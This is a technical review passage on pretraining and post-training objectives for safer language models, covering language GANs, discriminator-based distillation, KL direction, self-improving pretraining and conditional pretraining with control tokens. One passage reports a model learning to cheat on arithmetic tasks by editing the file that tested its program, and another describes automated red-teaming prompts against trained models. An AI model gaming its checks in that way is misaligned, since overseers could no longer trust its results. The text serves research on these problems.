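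The same conclusion follows from a theorem by Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. Their method uses one pretrained model as both generator and discriminator. The model writes new examples after seeing a few real ones, then estimates whether an example is real from the probabilities it gives to the words "Real" and "Fake". Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity, the generator reaches its optimum only by matching the real distribution, which includes any harmful examples in the dataset.

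### Why language GANs lost to maximum likelihood

The main argument for language GANs was that they would produce better text. Maximum likelihood trains a model to continue human text, but when the model generates, it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many blamed it for incoherent output. A GAN avoids the mismatch because it trains on its own text.

Several early papers reported that GANs wrote better text, but they measured only quality. Caccia et al. (2018) point out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a model could get a perfect quality score by repeating one good sentence. In a standard synthetic test, a small random network supplies the training text in place of a human author, and the score is the average negative log probability that this network gives to a model's generated text (lower is better). Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and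 8.74. Maximum likelihood scored 9.40 with ordinary sampling but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, better than all four GANs. At a temperature of 0.001 it scored 4.58 by repeating a single sequence.

To compare the methods fairly, Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of each model and measured quality and diversity. They also built their own GAN with the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as they tried for maximum likelihood. On synthetic data and on news text, maximum likelihood gave better quality than the GANs trained with policy gradients at every level of diversity. On news text, LeakGAN scored 0.27 for overlap with real news and 0.51 for overlap among its own sentences. Maximum likelihood at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41, so its sentences were closer to real news and less like one another.

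Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training on discrete tokens. Their best GANs used the smallest learning rates and had considerable maximum likelihood training beforehand, so adversarial training changed them least. The generator's entropy dropped sharply when adversarial training began. The better scores in earlier papers may therefore have come largely from a narrower range of sentences.

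A later system, ScratchGAN, significantly narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that its text was slightly more consistent over long stretches than text from maximum likelihood, but less consistent from word to word. These experiments show that a GAN can look better simply because it has lost coverage, though they used much smaller models than today's and don't prove that adversarial pretraining must fail. A toxicity test could mislead in the same way, because a collapsed model would pass easily if the most common reply to each prompt was harmless.

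### Discriminators for models that can already write

Discriminators have since returned in post-training, where the generator starts out fluent and the reference texts are a chosen set. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used one to copy a commercial model that reveals its answers but not its probabilities. They collected responses from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 user prompts. The discriminator, a copy of the student with an added output for a score, learns to rate the teacher's response D_teacher above the student's response D_student by minimising

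−log σ(D_teacher − D_student)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The student then learns by reinforcement learning to raise its own score, and the two networks keep training together.

Before adversarial training begins, the student trains for one epoch on the teacher's responses with ordinary cross-entropy, and the discriminator trains for one epoch on the same data. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for two Qwen2.5 students on held-out user prompts. The teacher scored 51.7 on the same scale.

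| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Adversarial distillation | 50.8 | 52.1 |

The differences are small, but the adversarial method came first in all 20 comparisons, across five students and four test sets. Preparation mattered a great deal. When the discriminator had none, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

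The discriminator also had to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, the student did not do this over thousands of steps. In a toy test where the student was a single bell curve, adversarial training still concentrated it on the target peaks it could reach, while ordinary fine-tuning spread it over all of them.

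*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with an automatic correctness check, such as a set of unit tests. The reward for an answer is the check's result, 0 or 1, multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote it, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. With an ideal discriminator, the expected reward is the rate of correct answers times Σ QP/(Q + P), where P now stands for the human demonstrations. That sum is largest, at one half, when the model's answers match the demonstrations.

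In repairing faulty programs, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as human ones. Training on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. For stories, a language model judge preferred the generated story to a human one 22% of the time with the method, up from 2%. Training on a judge's preferences alone produced a slightly higher rate, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

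The third task is the most relevant to safety. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a program, and it could cheat by editing the file that tested the program. Training on the flawed test alone soon taught it to cheat. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated on about 1% of answers. The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, cheating stayed above 96% at both strengths tested.

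One in ten demonstrations was a cheat. Suppose that 96% of the model's passing answers are cheats. An ideal discriminator then gives a cheat a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09, and an honest answer 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or 0.96. This gap pushes the model away from cheating, and it would disappear once the model's cheating rate fell to the 10% found in the demonstrations. The measured cheating rate was well below 10%, perhaps because training favoured the more common kind of demonstration. If so, mode-seeking helped, since most demonstrations were honest. Damani and colleagues caution that their method won't always prevent cheating and needs demonstrations of desirable behaviour.

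They also report that adversarial training remained unstable and took some engineering to control. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely. Giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable.

Much of the improvement in both systems' output comes from the choice of reference texts. A discriminator rewards care when it compares a model with careful answers, but if it used an unfiltered web corpus instead, it would reward everything people write there, in proportion to how often they write it. Using a discriminator to make a base model safer would therefore require selecting good text, as filtering does.

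### Distillation from a teacher with known probabilities

Reverse KL is now a standard objective in on-policy distillation, where the teacher is another language model and P(x) is therefore known. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. The reward for a token is

log P(token | context) − log Q(token | context)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.6, and if the probabilities are reversed, it is +1.6. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this method matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with a tenth of the computation.

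Reverse KL measurably reduces variety. Jin and colleagues compared an eight-billion-parameter teacher with a distilled student of 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Uncertainty was high (an entropy of at least 1 nat) for 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. At such points, a solution could often proceed in several ways. In a toy test with 80 possible outputs, reverse KL rewards also made training unstable when the teacher was uncertain. The student's most likely output changed 84 times on average, compared with 7 times under a more confident teacher.

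Their remedy adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. *ReTaCo* (2026) explains that forward KL can restore options the student has almost lost, which it would relearn only very slowly under reverse KL. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the change raised a four-billion-parameter student's average accuracy by 1.8 points and its pass@8 by 5.1 points. The larger gain in pass@8 suggests that the student recovered some of its coverage.

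The remedy from Jin and colleagues may not help on other tasks. When Li and colleagues tested it on instruction following, it beat plain reverse KL for one of three teacher–student pairs and scored lower for the other two. They instead vary the weight λ from token to token, setting it to 1 minus the ratio of the teacher's entropy to its maximum possible value. This improved the average score for all three pairs, for example from 18.1 to 21.6 for a small GPT-2 student.

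Under their formula, with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, α exceeds 1 unless the teacher's entropy is above 5.4 nats. At an entropy of 1 nat, α is nearly 10. The ideal student is therefore more concentrated than the teacher at most tokens. The tests scored overlap with reference answers, which can reward such concentration and is a poor measure of coverage.

Zucchet and Linderman explain how the direction of KL affects entropy. At an optimum of forward KL, the student's average entropy is

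H(Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

so a student that can't fully match its teacher is more uncertain than the teacher. The right-hand side is the training loss, which gives a simple test. If a model's entropy were below its loss, it would be overconfident, and scaling down all its scores would reduce the loss. Zucchet and Linderman measured both quantities in the OLMo 2 and Pythia families of open models, and they agreed closely. Models pretrained by maximum likelihood thus tend to spread probability onto text outside the data, and are not overconfident about common text.

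Reverse KL usually has the opposite effect and lowers entropy below the teacher's. In simulations with a simple softmax model, it lowered entropy until the task became too hard for the student, then raised it instead. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with real language models, it only lowered entropy. They also tested the direction of KL separately from the source of the training text, since on-policy distillation usually changes both. The direction had two to three times the effect of the source, and training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly.

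This narrowing can also compound. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information, such as feedback on its answer. That information makes the teacher's predictions more certain, and any variety the student loses is also missing from its next teacher. Entropy collapsed when this setup used reverse KL. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, with a teacher that changed slowly, prevented the collapse.

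The choice between forward and reverse KL matters less as the student improves. If a student starts close to its teacher and can match it, the two give the same updates to a first approximation. A very capable base model might therefore gain little from reverse KL, even if someone could compute P(x) for web text.

Developers pretrain some small models by distilling larger ones, and reverse KL is feasible in that setting. If the teacher was an ordinary base model, the student would learn to write threats in the contexts where the teacher most often writes them. The student would be reliably safer only if the teacher were safer, and using a safer teacher changes the target distribution.

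## Rewarding a model's own continuations during pretraining

A developer can reward harmlessness directly by having a judge score the text that the model writes, whereas a discriminator rewards resemblance to reference texts. Using the judge's scores as rewards in pretraining changes the target distribution, and the size of the change follows from a short derivation.

### Two routes to the reward-tilted distribution

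Suppose that training maximises the average reward of the model's text, minus a penalty for moving away from the data:

J(Q) = Σ Q(x) r(x) − β KL(Q‖P)

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives this as the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a fine-tuned model in place of P. The best Q is the reward-tilted distribution, which an earlier section used without deriving it. Written out with its scaling constant, it is

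P′(x) = P(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log[P′(x)/P(x)] + β log Z. Putting this into J(Q) cancels the terms in P and leaves

J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q‖P′)

Z does not depend on the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore minimises reverse KL to the tilted distribution.

A developer can also minimise forward KL to the same target:

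KL(P′‖Q) = constant − (1/Z) Σ P(x) exp(r(x)/β) log Q(x)

This is ordinary log loss on the corpus, with each document weighted by exp(r(x)/β). Researchers call it reward-weighted regression. The next section gives its measured results. The table shows the weights and the target for the running example when threats get a reward of −1, everything else gets 0, and β is 0.25.

| Continuation | Share in the data | Weight | Share in the target |
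|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless small talk | 60% | 1 | 79.5% |
| Threats | 25% | 0.018 | 0.6% |
| Good advice | 10% | 1 | 13.3% |
| Garbage | 5% | 1 | 6.6% |

Threats almost disappear, and the other three kinds stay in the same proportions to one another. Garbage becomes slightly more common because the reward depends only on harm.

Reward-weighted regression trains only on corpus documents, so it never penalises a threat that the model words in a new way. Reinforcement learning scores whatever the model writes, but it needs the probability of that text under P. Obtaining this probability was the main obstacle to using reverse KL in pretraining. After some ordinary pretraining, a frozen copy of the model can stand in for P, but a run that starts from scratch has no such copy.

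The tilt also changes which continuations a model does best to keep under reverse KL when it can't fit the whole target. Before the tilt, a model that could hold only two of the four continuations did best by keeping the threats and dropping the good advice. With the tilted target, keeping small talk and advice gives a reverse KL of 0.08, while keeping small talk and threats gives 0.22. The model now does better by keeping the advice, because the target includes a judgement of harm.

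The penalty for leaving the data preserves coverage. *Beyond RLHF* describes a dilemma in choosing β, because the solution becomes deterministic as β shrinks to zero, while a larger β holds back learning from the reward. In the running example, however, all harmless replies tie for the highest reward, so shrinking β towards zero leaves them in their original proportions. But if β is exactly zero, P drops out of the objective, and a model that writes only garbage earns the maximum reward.

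### Self-improving pretraining

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, report the main test of judged continuations as a route to a safer base model. The researchers, at Meta, call the method self-improving pretraining. It splits each document into a prefix and a suffix of 128 tokens, and it treats the suffix as something to improve on. An existing post-trained model can play two roles:

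- As a rewriter, it produces a safer or better version of the suffix.
- As a judge, it scores candidate continuations of the prefix. These can be the original suffix, the rewrite, and "rollouts", which are continuations that the model in training has just written.

The prefix stays unchanged, even when it is abusive. The model is therefore trained to continue unsafe text safely, which would not be possible if the developer had removed or rewritten the whole document.

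For the safety experiments, the judge was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training. It classified each candidate as safe or unsafe and compared candidates in pairs for quality, and the reward combined the averaged results. The rewriter also needed extra training, because the original Llama model refused to rewrite unsafe text. When a suffix was already safe, the rewriter received a reward of 1 for copying it exactly and 0 otherwise, which discouraged needless changes.

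The main training method was online DPO (direct preference optimisation). It takes the highest-scoring candidate y⁺ and the lowest-scoring one y⁻. In its usual form, DPO then minimises

−log σ(γ log[Q(y⁺)/Q₀(y⁺)] − γ log[Q(y⁻)/Q₀(y⁻)])

where σ is the function used for the discriminator above, Q₀ is a fixed reference model and γ sets the strength of the update. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer y⁺ to y⁻ more strongly than the reference does. DPO derives from the same penalised objective as the tilted distribution, though taking only the best and worst candidates makes the connection loose. It can also learn from text that the model did not write, such as an original suffix.

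A simpler alternative, reward-filtered likelihood, applies ordinary log loss to the highest-scoring candidate and ignores the rest. The runs from scratch used this method.

### Results in continued pretraining

Tan and colleagues first continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used web documents selected for unsafe content, so that the model would train on many unsafe prefixes. The run with the best safety results compared the original suffix with 16 rollouts and used no rewrites.

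Safety in the table is the percentage of continuations that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated safe, given as a weighted average over five test sets. The benchmark column averages eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-OSS-120B chose the model's continuation of an unsafe prefix over the original Llama model's.

| Training | Safety | Benchmarks | Quality |
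|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 76.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Log loss on original text | 75.5 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| Log loss on rewritten suffixes | 86.5 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| Online DPO, suffix and 16 rollouts | 91.1 | 49.1 | 77.7 |
| Log loss on one unjudged rollout | 99.5 | 29.5 | 0.2 |

Online DPO raised safety by 14.2 points without lowering the benchmark average. It improved propensity much more than resistance. On held-out web text with unsafe prefixes, the share of safe outputs rose from 68.0% to 93.4%, and on RealToxicityPrompts it rose from 88.1% to 96.0%. On XSTest's unsafe requests, which are direct questions, the share rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%.

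The benchmark average also hides a loss of accuracy. In the safety run, the score on a set of factuality tests fell from 42.3 to 38.0, compared with 40.8 after ordinary training on the same data. A separate run that rewarded factuality raised the score to 57.6, so a developer who wants to keep accuracy needs a judge that explicitly rewards it.

Part of the safety gain may not need a safety reward. A run on cleaner web text, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, rewarded only quality and still raised the safety score to 84.9, more than half of the improvement. Perhaps abusive continuations are often incoherent as well, or the judge gave them lower scores for being abusive. The comparison can't settle this, because the judge and the data also differed.

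Safety scores generally rose with more rollouts, but unevenly. The scores were 82.5, 86.2, 85.2, 85.4 and 91.1 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, respectively, alongside the original suffix. Adding a rewrite to the 16 rollouts lowered the score to 88.9.

### Safe but meaningless text

The model trained on one of its own continuations for each prefix, without a judge, had the highest safety score in the table but was the worst model. Tan and colleagues found that it had collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words or symbols, which the safety judge almost always accepted.

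The mathematics of log loss suggests why this happened. The average update from a model's own samples is

Σ Q(x) ∇log Q(x) = Σ ∇Q(x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The training therefore has no preferred direction, and only the luck of each sample moves the model. A continuation that happens to come up becomes slightly more likely to come up again, and one that disappears never returns. Nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards real text.

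A safety score therefore needs a quality score beside it. The collapse would also have shown up on capability benchmarks, where the average fell to 29.5. But a quality score doesn't measure coverage. Tan and colleagues computed these quality and safety scores on the single continuation the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token, so a model with one good reply to each prefix would score as well as one with many.

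### Pretraining from scratch

Tan and colleagues also trained the model from scratch for 21,000 steps. The quality columns again give the percentage of wins against the original Llama model.

| Training | Safety | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on original suffixes | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Log loss on rewritten suffixes | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Better of suffix and rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
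| Better of rollout and rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

Ordinary maximum likelihood on rewritten suffixes accounts for 11.5 of the 12.3 points by which safety improved, so most of the gain came from changing the text. The last three safety scores are so close that their order probably means little. The judge and the rollouts mainly improved quality, though the results depended on the prefix. The rollout run did far better than the others on ordinary text, but after unsafe prefixes it lost more often than the run that chose between suffix and rewrite.

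These models produced poor text. The ordinary one won only 1.3% of comparisons with the original Llama model, yet its safety score was 8.3 points higher, which is another sign that poor text can score as safe. If the batch size was the same as in continued pretraining, the 21,000 steps covered only about 690 million suffix tokens, which is very little for a model of this size. The experiment shows that training on judged continuations can work from random initial weights, but it was much smaller than a full pretraining run.

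### Computation and the judge

Each continued-pretraining run took 2,000 steps on 64 GPUs, with 256 prefixes per step. At 16 rollouts per prefix, the model generated about a billion tokens to learn from suffixes containing 66 million. Comparing every pair among 17 candidates requires 136 quality comparisons per prefix, or about 70 million per run, not counting repeated judgements and safety checks. The judge had more than five times as many parameters as the model being trained. On a corpus of a trillion tokens, the same procedure would need about a trillion comparisons.

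Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, and they stopped at 16 rollouts to limit the computation. Comparing all the candidates with just one of them takes less computation, but in the safety experiment this lowered the quality score on unsafe prefixes from 77.7 to 51.9. They argue that the method will become more attractive as computing power grows and fresh text runs out.

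The method also requires an existing model with good judgement, which must have come from an ordinary training pipeline, at least the first time. The new model is trained to meet that model's standard of safety, and here the instruction to the safety judge was little more than a request to say whether a text was safe. The evaluation used the same instruction with a different judge model, so the training closely matched the test.

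Capable judges can disagree substantially. Tan and colleagues used several models to check 200 continuations from ordinary web documents for false statements. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o found definite falsehoods in 2% of them and GPT-OSS-120B in 21%. Before its extra training, the smaller Llama judge was close to chance at judging quality because it chose passages that felt complete over ones that fitted the context.

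A later extension trains the new model to assess its own continuations by imitating the judge. After each continuation, the model writes a short assessment and a verdict of safe or unsafe. This raised average safety to 94.6, and to 98.2 when the model wrote eight continuations and used its verdicts to choose among them. On the unsafe XSTest requests, the model reached 69.5% without this selection and 88.5% with it.

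The self-judging model needed equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Its continuations became safer during training, so without balancing, almost all its examples were safe and it learned to judge nearly everything safe.

### Reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood

Reward-filtered likelihood uses the standard pretraining loss on text that a judge has selected. In October 2026, Song and colleagues showed that some standard forms of reinforcement learning can be described in the same way. They start from MaxRL (maximum likelihood reinforcement learning), which applies when a response either succeeds or fails.

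Let r(y) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p = Σ Q(y) r(y) be the model's chance of success on a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, and MaxRL maximises log p. The gradient is

∇log p = (1/p) Σ Q(y) r(y) ∇log Q(y) = Σ Q⁺(y) ∇log Q(y)

where Q⁺(y) = Q(y) r(y)/p is the distribution of the model's successful responses. The right-hand side is exactly the gradient for maximum likelihood training on text drawn from Q⁺. In practice, the program samples perhaps 16 responses and gives each success a weight of one over the success rate. If four succeed, each gets a weight of 4 and the failures get zero.

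REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, fits the same successful responses but gives more weight to prompts that the model handles well. A prompt with a 50% success rate counts 50 times as much as one with a 1% success rate, compared with about seven times as much under MaxRL with 16 samples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes a similar resemblance between REINFORCE and STaR, an earlier method that trains only on successful responses, using the next-token loss.

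"Replacing maximum likelihood" is therefore a misleading name for this kind of training, because the loss stays the same and the model's own successful responses replace some or all of the corpus. For safety, the important choices are who defines success and how much ordinary text remains. This equivalence covers only some objectives, and online DPO fits it less neatly because it also makes rejected text less likely.

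A large difference from pretraining on a fixed corpus is that the target moves with the model. The forward KL from Q⁺ to Q is −log p, so it reaches zero once every response succeeds. If success means avoiding threats, a model that only makes small talk has already reached the minimum, even though log loss on the original corpus would heavily penalise it for never giving advice.

Mixing in some of the original data restores that protection but also brings back some threats. Suppose that 5% of the training text for the running example comes from the data and the rest from the model's harmless replies. If the model fits this mixture perfectly, threats settle at 1.25% of its replies, and the other three kinds keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the data. Using a filtered or rewritten corpus in place of the original data would preserve the advice without restoring the threats.

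Song and colleagues tested how such mixtures affect capability. They call the approach unified training because corpus text and successful responses share one loss and can be used during the same period, whereas staged training uses each source in a separate phase.

In the first experiment, models with 124 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and on worked solutions to logic puzzles, and then with reinforcement learning on puzzles. After equal numbers of reinforcement learning updates, the best unified models were more accurate than the best staged ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. When total computation was equal, unified training gave higher accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training gave higher accuracy in between.

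The paper is inconsistent about which training method gives better coverage, measured by pass@16. According to its opening figure, unified training gives better coverage for the same computation, but according to a sentence in the discussion, staged training does. On the largest puzzles, the paper reports that unified training led in both accuracy and coverage at almost every budget.

The second experiment mixed ordinary text, mathematics and code into reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a model with 760 million parameters. Raising the mixed-in share from zero to 5% barely changed accuracy on mathematics, and the largest shares gave the best pass@16. Loss on held-out text of the same kind fell below its starting value, whereas staged training raised it, but accuracy on coding got worse.

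A KL penalty towards the starting model did not give the same combination of benefits at any strength tested. The strongest penalty substantially reduced both accuracy and coverage on mathematics. With 2% mixing, REINFORCE was more accurate and MaxRL had better coverage, as expected from how each method handles hard prompts. The tests covered reasoning, coding and general knowledge, but not safety.

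### Rewards for predicting the corpus

Most other work on reinforcement learning in pretraining aims to improve reasoning and takes its rewards from the corpus. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason before each prediction and reward it for predicting the next token correctly. They report more accurate next-token prediction and a better starting point for later reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the method for using excessive resources and needing a base model that can already reason.

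A reward for correct guesses has a different optimum from log loss. In the running example, if we treat each continuation as a single token, a model that guesses in proportion to the data is right 43.5% of the time, while one that always guesses small talk is right 60% of the time. Like the first approximation in MixCE, the reward alone therefore favours concentrating on the most common continuation, even where that continuation is a threat.

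*RLP* (2025) instead rewards a chain of thought by how much it helps the model predict the text that follows. If a thought raises the probability of the next token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. This keeps the logarithmic score of maximum likelihood, so it doesn't favor the most common guess. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's average across eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for predicting longer stretches of text.

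Tan and colleagues tried something similar with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained it on text with added reasoning steps, then used a judge to reward continuations that matched the original text closely enough. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, this model averaged 38% on difficult reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a model that skipped the extra stage.

With rewards of this kind, the corpus determines what counts as a good continuation, so a thought that helps predict a threat is rewarded as much as one that helps predict a proof. Only Tan and colleagues appear to have published safety measurements for reinforcement learning as a pretraining objective.

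## Conditional pretraining: labelling harmful text and keeping it

In conditional pretraining, a program labels the corpus once, before training starts. It splits each document into segments, such as sentences, scores each segment and puts a control token in front of it. A control token is an extra entry in the model's vocabulary that carries a label, here "good" or "bad". The model then trains by maximum likelihood on all of the text, including the labels. To generate text, a developer prompts the model with the "good" token and samples a continuation.

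Suppose a labeller in the running example catches 90% of the threats and flags nothing else. A model that fits the labelled data perfectly would write the following.

| Continuation | Share in the data | Under the good label | Under the bad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless small talk | 60% | 77.4% | 0 |
| Threats | 25% | 3.2% | 100% |
| Good advice | 10% | 12.9% | 0 |
| Garbage | 5% | 6.5% | 0 |

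A filter that used the same labeller would leave exactly the mix in the third column. A filtered model is never trained on the threats that the labeller caught, while a conditionally trained model learns from them. Given the bad label, the conditionally trained model writes only threats, so it produces them more reliably than an ordinary model.

Bayes' rule describes the effect of the good label:

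P(x | good) = P(x) × P(good | x) / P(good)

This is the reward-tilted distribution again, with log P(good | x) in place of r(x)/β. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues more generally that alignment can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. Conditional pretraining targets the tilted distribution while keeping the original one, P, as a target. The good and bad distributions, weighted by how often each label occurs, add up to P, so the model still covers the whole corpus. However, sampling only under the good label gives the narrower coverage of a filtered model.

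### Six objectives on the same text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) opened this line of work with the experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: less toxic text, less personal data, and Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. Automatic tools supplied the rewards. For toxicity, a sentence's reward was minus the probability that it was toxic, as estimated by the Detoxify classifier. For personal data, the reward was minus the number of names, email addresses and similar items per character. For code, it was minus the number of style violations per character in each line.

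In the table below, s is a segment with reward R(s), w is a single token, and every probability is conditional on the preceding text. The developer chooses t, α and β.

| Objective | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Σ log Q(s) |
| Filtering | Σ log Q(s) over documents whose average reward exceeds t |
| Conditional training | Σ log Q(c, s), where c is the good token if R(s) ≥ t and the bad token otherwise |
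| Unlikelihood | Σ log Q(s) over good segments + α Σ log(1 − Q(w)) over the tokens of bad segments |
| Reward-weighted regression | Σ exp(R(s)/β) log Q(s) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | α Σ exp((R(s) − V(w))/β) log Q(w) − (1 − α) Σ (V(w) − R(s))² |

With filtering, the model trained repeatedly on the surviving documents until it had processed as many tokens as the other models. In the last row, V(w) is the model's estimate of the reward that the segment will get, so a segment gets more weight when its reward is higher than that estimate.

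Unlikelihood is the only one of the six objectives that actively lowers the probability of bad text, but it targets that text poorly. A token with probability 0.9 contributes ln 0.1, or −2.3, to the objective, while one with probability 0.01 contributes only −0.01. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the predictable words of an insult, which are often the harmless ones.

With the settings used for toxicity, reward-weighted regression penalised harmful text very lightly. Rewards lay between −1 and 0, and β was 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of its weight. In the running example, that weighting would reduce threats from 25% to 11%.

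### Less toxic text, and what it cost

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them with the tools that had supplied the rewards. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after maximum likelihood and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Conditional training also had the best score on personal data, but filtering beat it on code style. Unlikelihood worked well on toxicity but achieved little on the other two tasks, and the two regression methods improved only slightly on maximum likelihood across all three. Scores for conditional training and filtering were still improving when training ended.

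One test of capability was fine-tuning each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives average scores for two of the three aims. A network with no pretraining scored 53.4.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
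| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Differences of a point or less are within the noise. The two regression methods may have done poorly on toxicity largely because of their batch size rather than their weighting. They used batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for the other objectives, so they made a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, where they used batches of 64, most of the deficit disappeared.

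The main capability measure was forward KL from GPT-3, a far larger model, estimated on text that GPT-3 wrote (for code, a version of OpenAI's Codex took GPT-3's place). Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours models trained by maximum likelihood, as GPT-3 was. A model can do worse on it just by avoiding text that GPT-3 would write. In the running example, the good-label distribution has a forward KL of 0.32 from the data, although only threats have been removed. Conditional training still had the best trade-off between this measure and the misalignment score on the toxicity task, and no method beat it on both measures in the other two tasks.

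Conditional training lost almost no capability on the language tasks, but this finding does not hold for code. Filtering lost the most capability of any method on code when measured by KL, yet it was the only alternative to match maximum likelihood at pass@100 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Conditional training did no better than the regression methods on this metric, which measures the coverage that post-training needs.

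### Red-teaming and late fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues tested the target model's resistance by having InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts likely to draw out bad text. Each round added 20 new prompts modelled on the most successful earlier ones, and the target model answered every prompt 512 times. They put the good token before each hostile prompt and prevented the model from generating the bad token.

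After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity, although it was the least robust on personal data, where it did worse than maximum likelihood. But every model kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

Averages also hide some bad cases. The most effective toxicity prompts that the paper lists scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the conditional one. On personal data, the conditional model did worse, with a score of 0.058 against 0.036 for the ordinary model. The prompts that produced the conditional model's score were lists of email addresses, which a model that continues text will extend whatever the label at the top.

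In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, labelling text from the start of pretraining worked better than introducing feedback objectives later. They took ordinary models that had trained on 50% or 90% of the data and switched them to each feedback objective for the rest. Conditional training from the start ended with a personal-data score of 0.0013 (lower is better), while the best late methods reached 0.0018 with half of the data and 0.0023 with a tenth. Red-teaming took ten rounds to bring the model labelled from the start to the score that a late-labelled model had after one round.

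This comparison is somewhat unfair to late labelling, because adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, a third of the shorter run. Today the usual alternative would be preference training or reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because they could not get competitive results.

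### Sources as labels

Google soon used conditional pretraining in a large model, PaLM 2. According to Korbak and colleagues, adding control tokens to only a fraction of its pretraining data gave good results for toxicity. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open pretraining corpus, notes that Google's account doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the work.

Other researchers have instead used labels to make pretraining more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain text for a "cooldown" over the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7 on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The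 method also helped at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, with one run per setting.

The labels also controlled the model's behaviour. With Wikipedia's domain name as the label, its samples were several times less toxic than those of an ordinary model without a label. With no worked examples in the prompt, it answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly under the name of a trivia site, 54.7% with no label and 53.6% under 4chan's. Nobody had scored the training text for toxicity or accuracy. The model had learned what each kind of site is like, so a developer doesn't need a classifier to get this much control.

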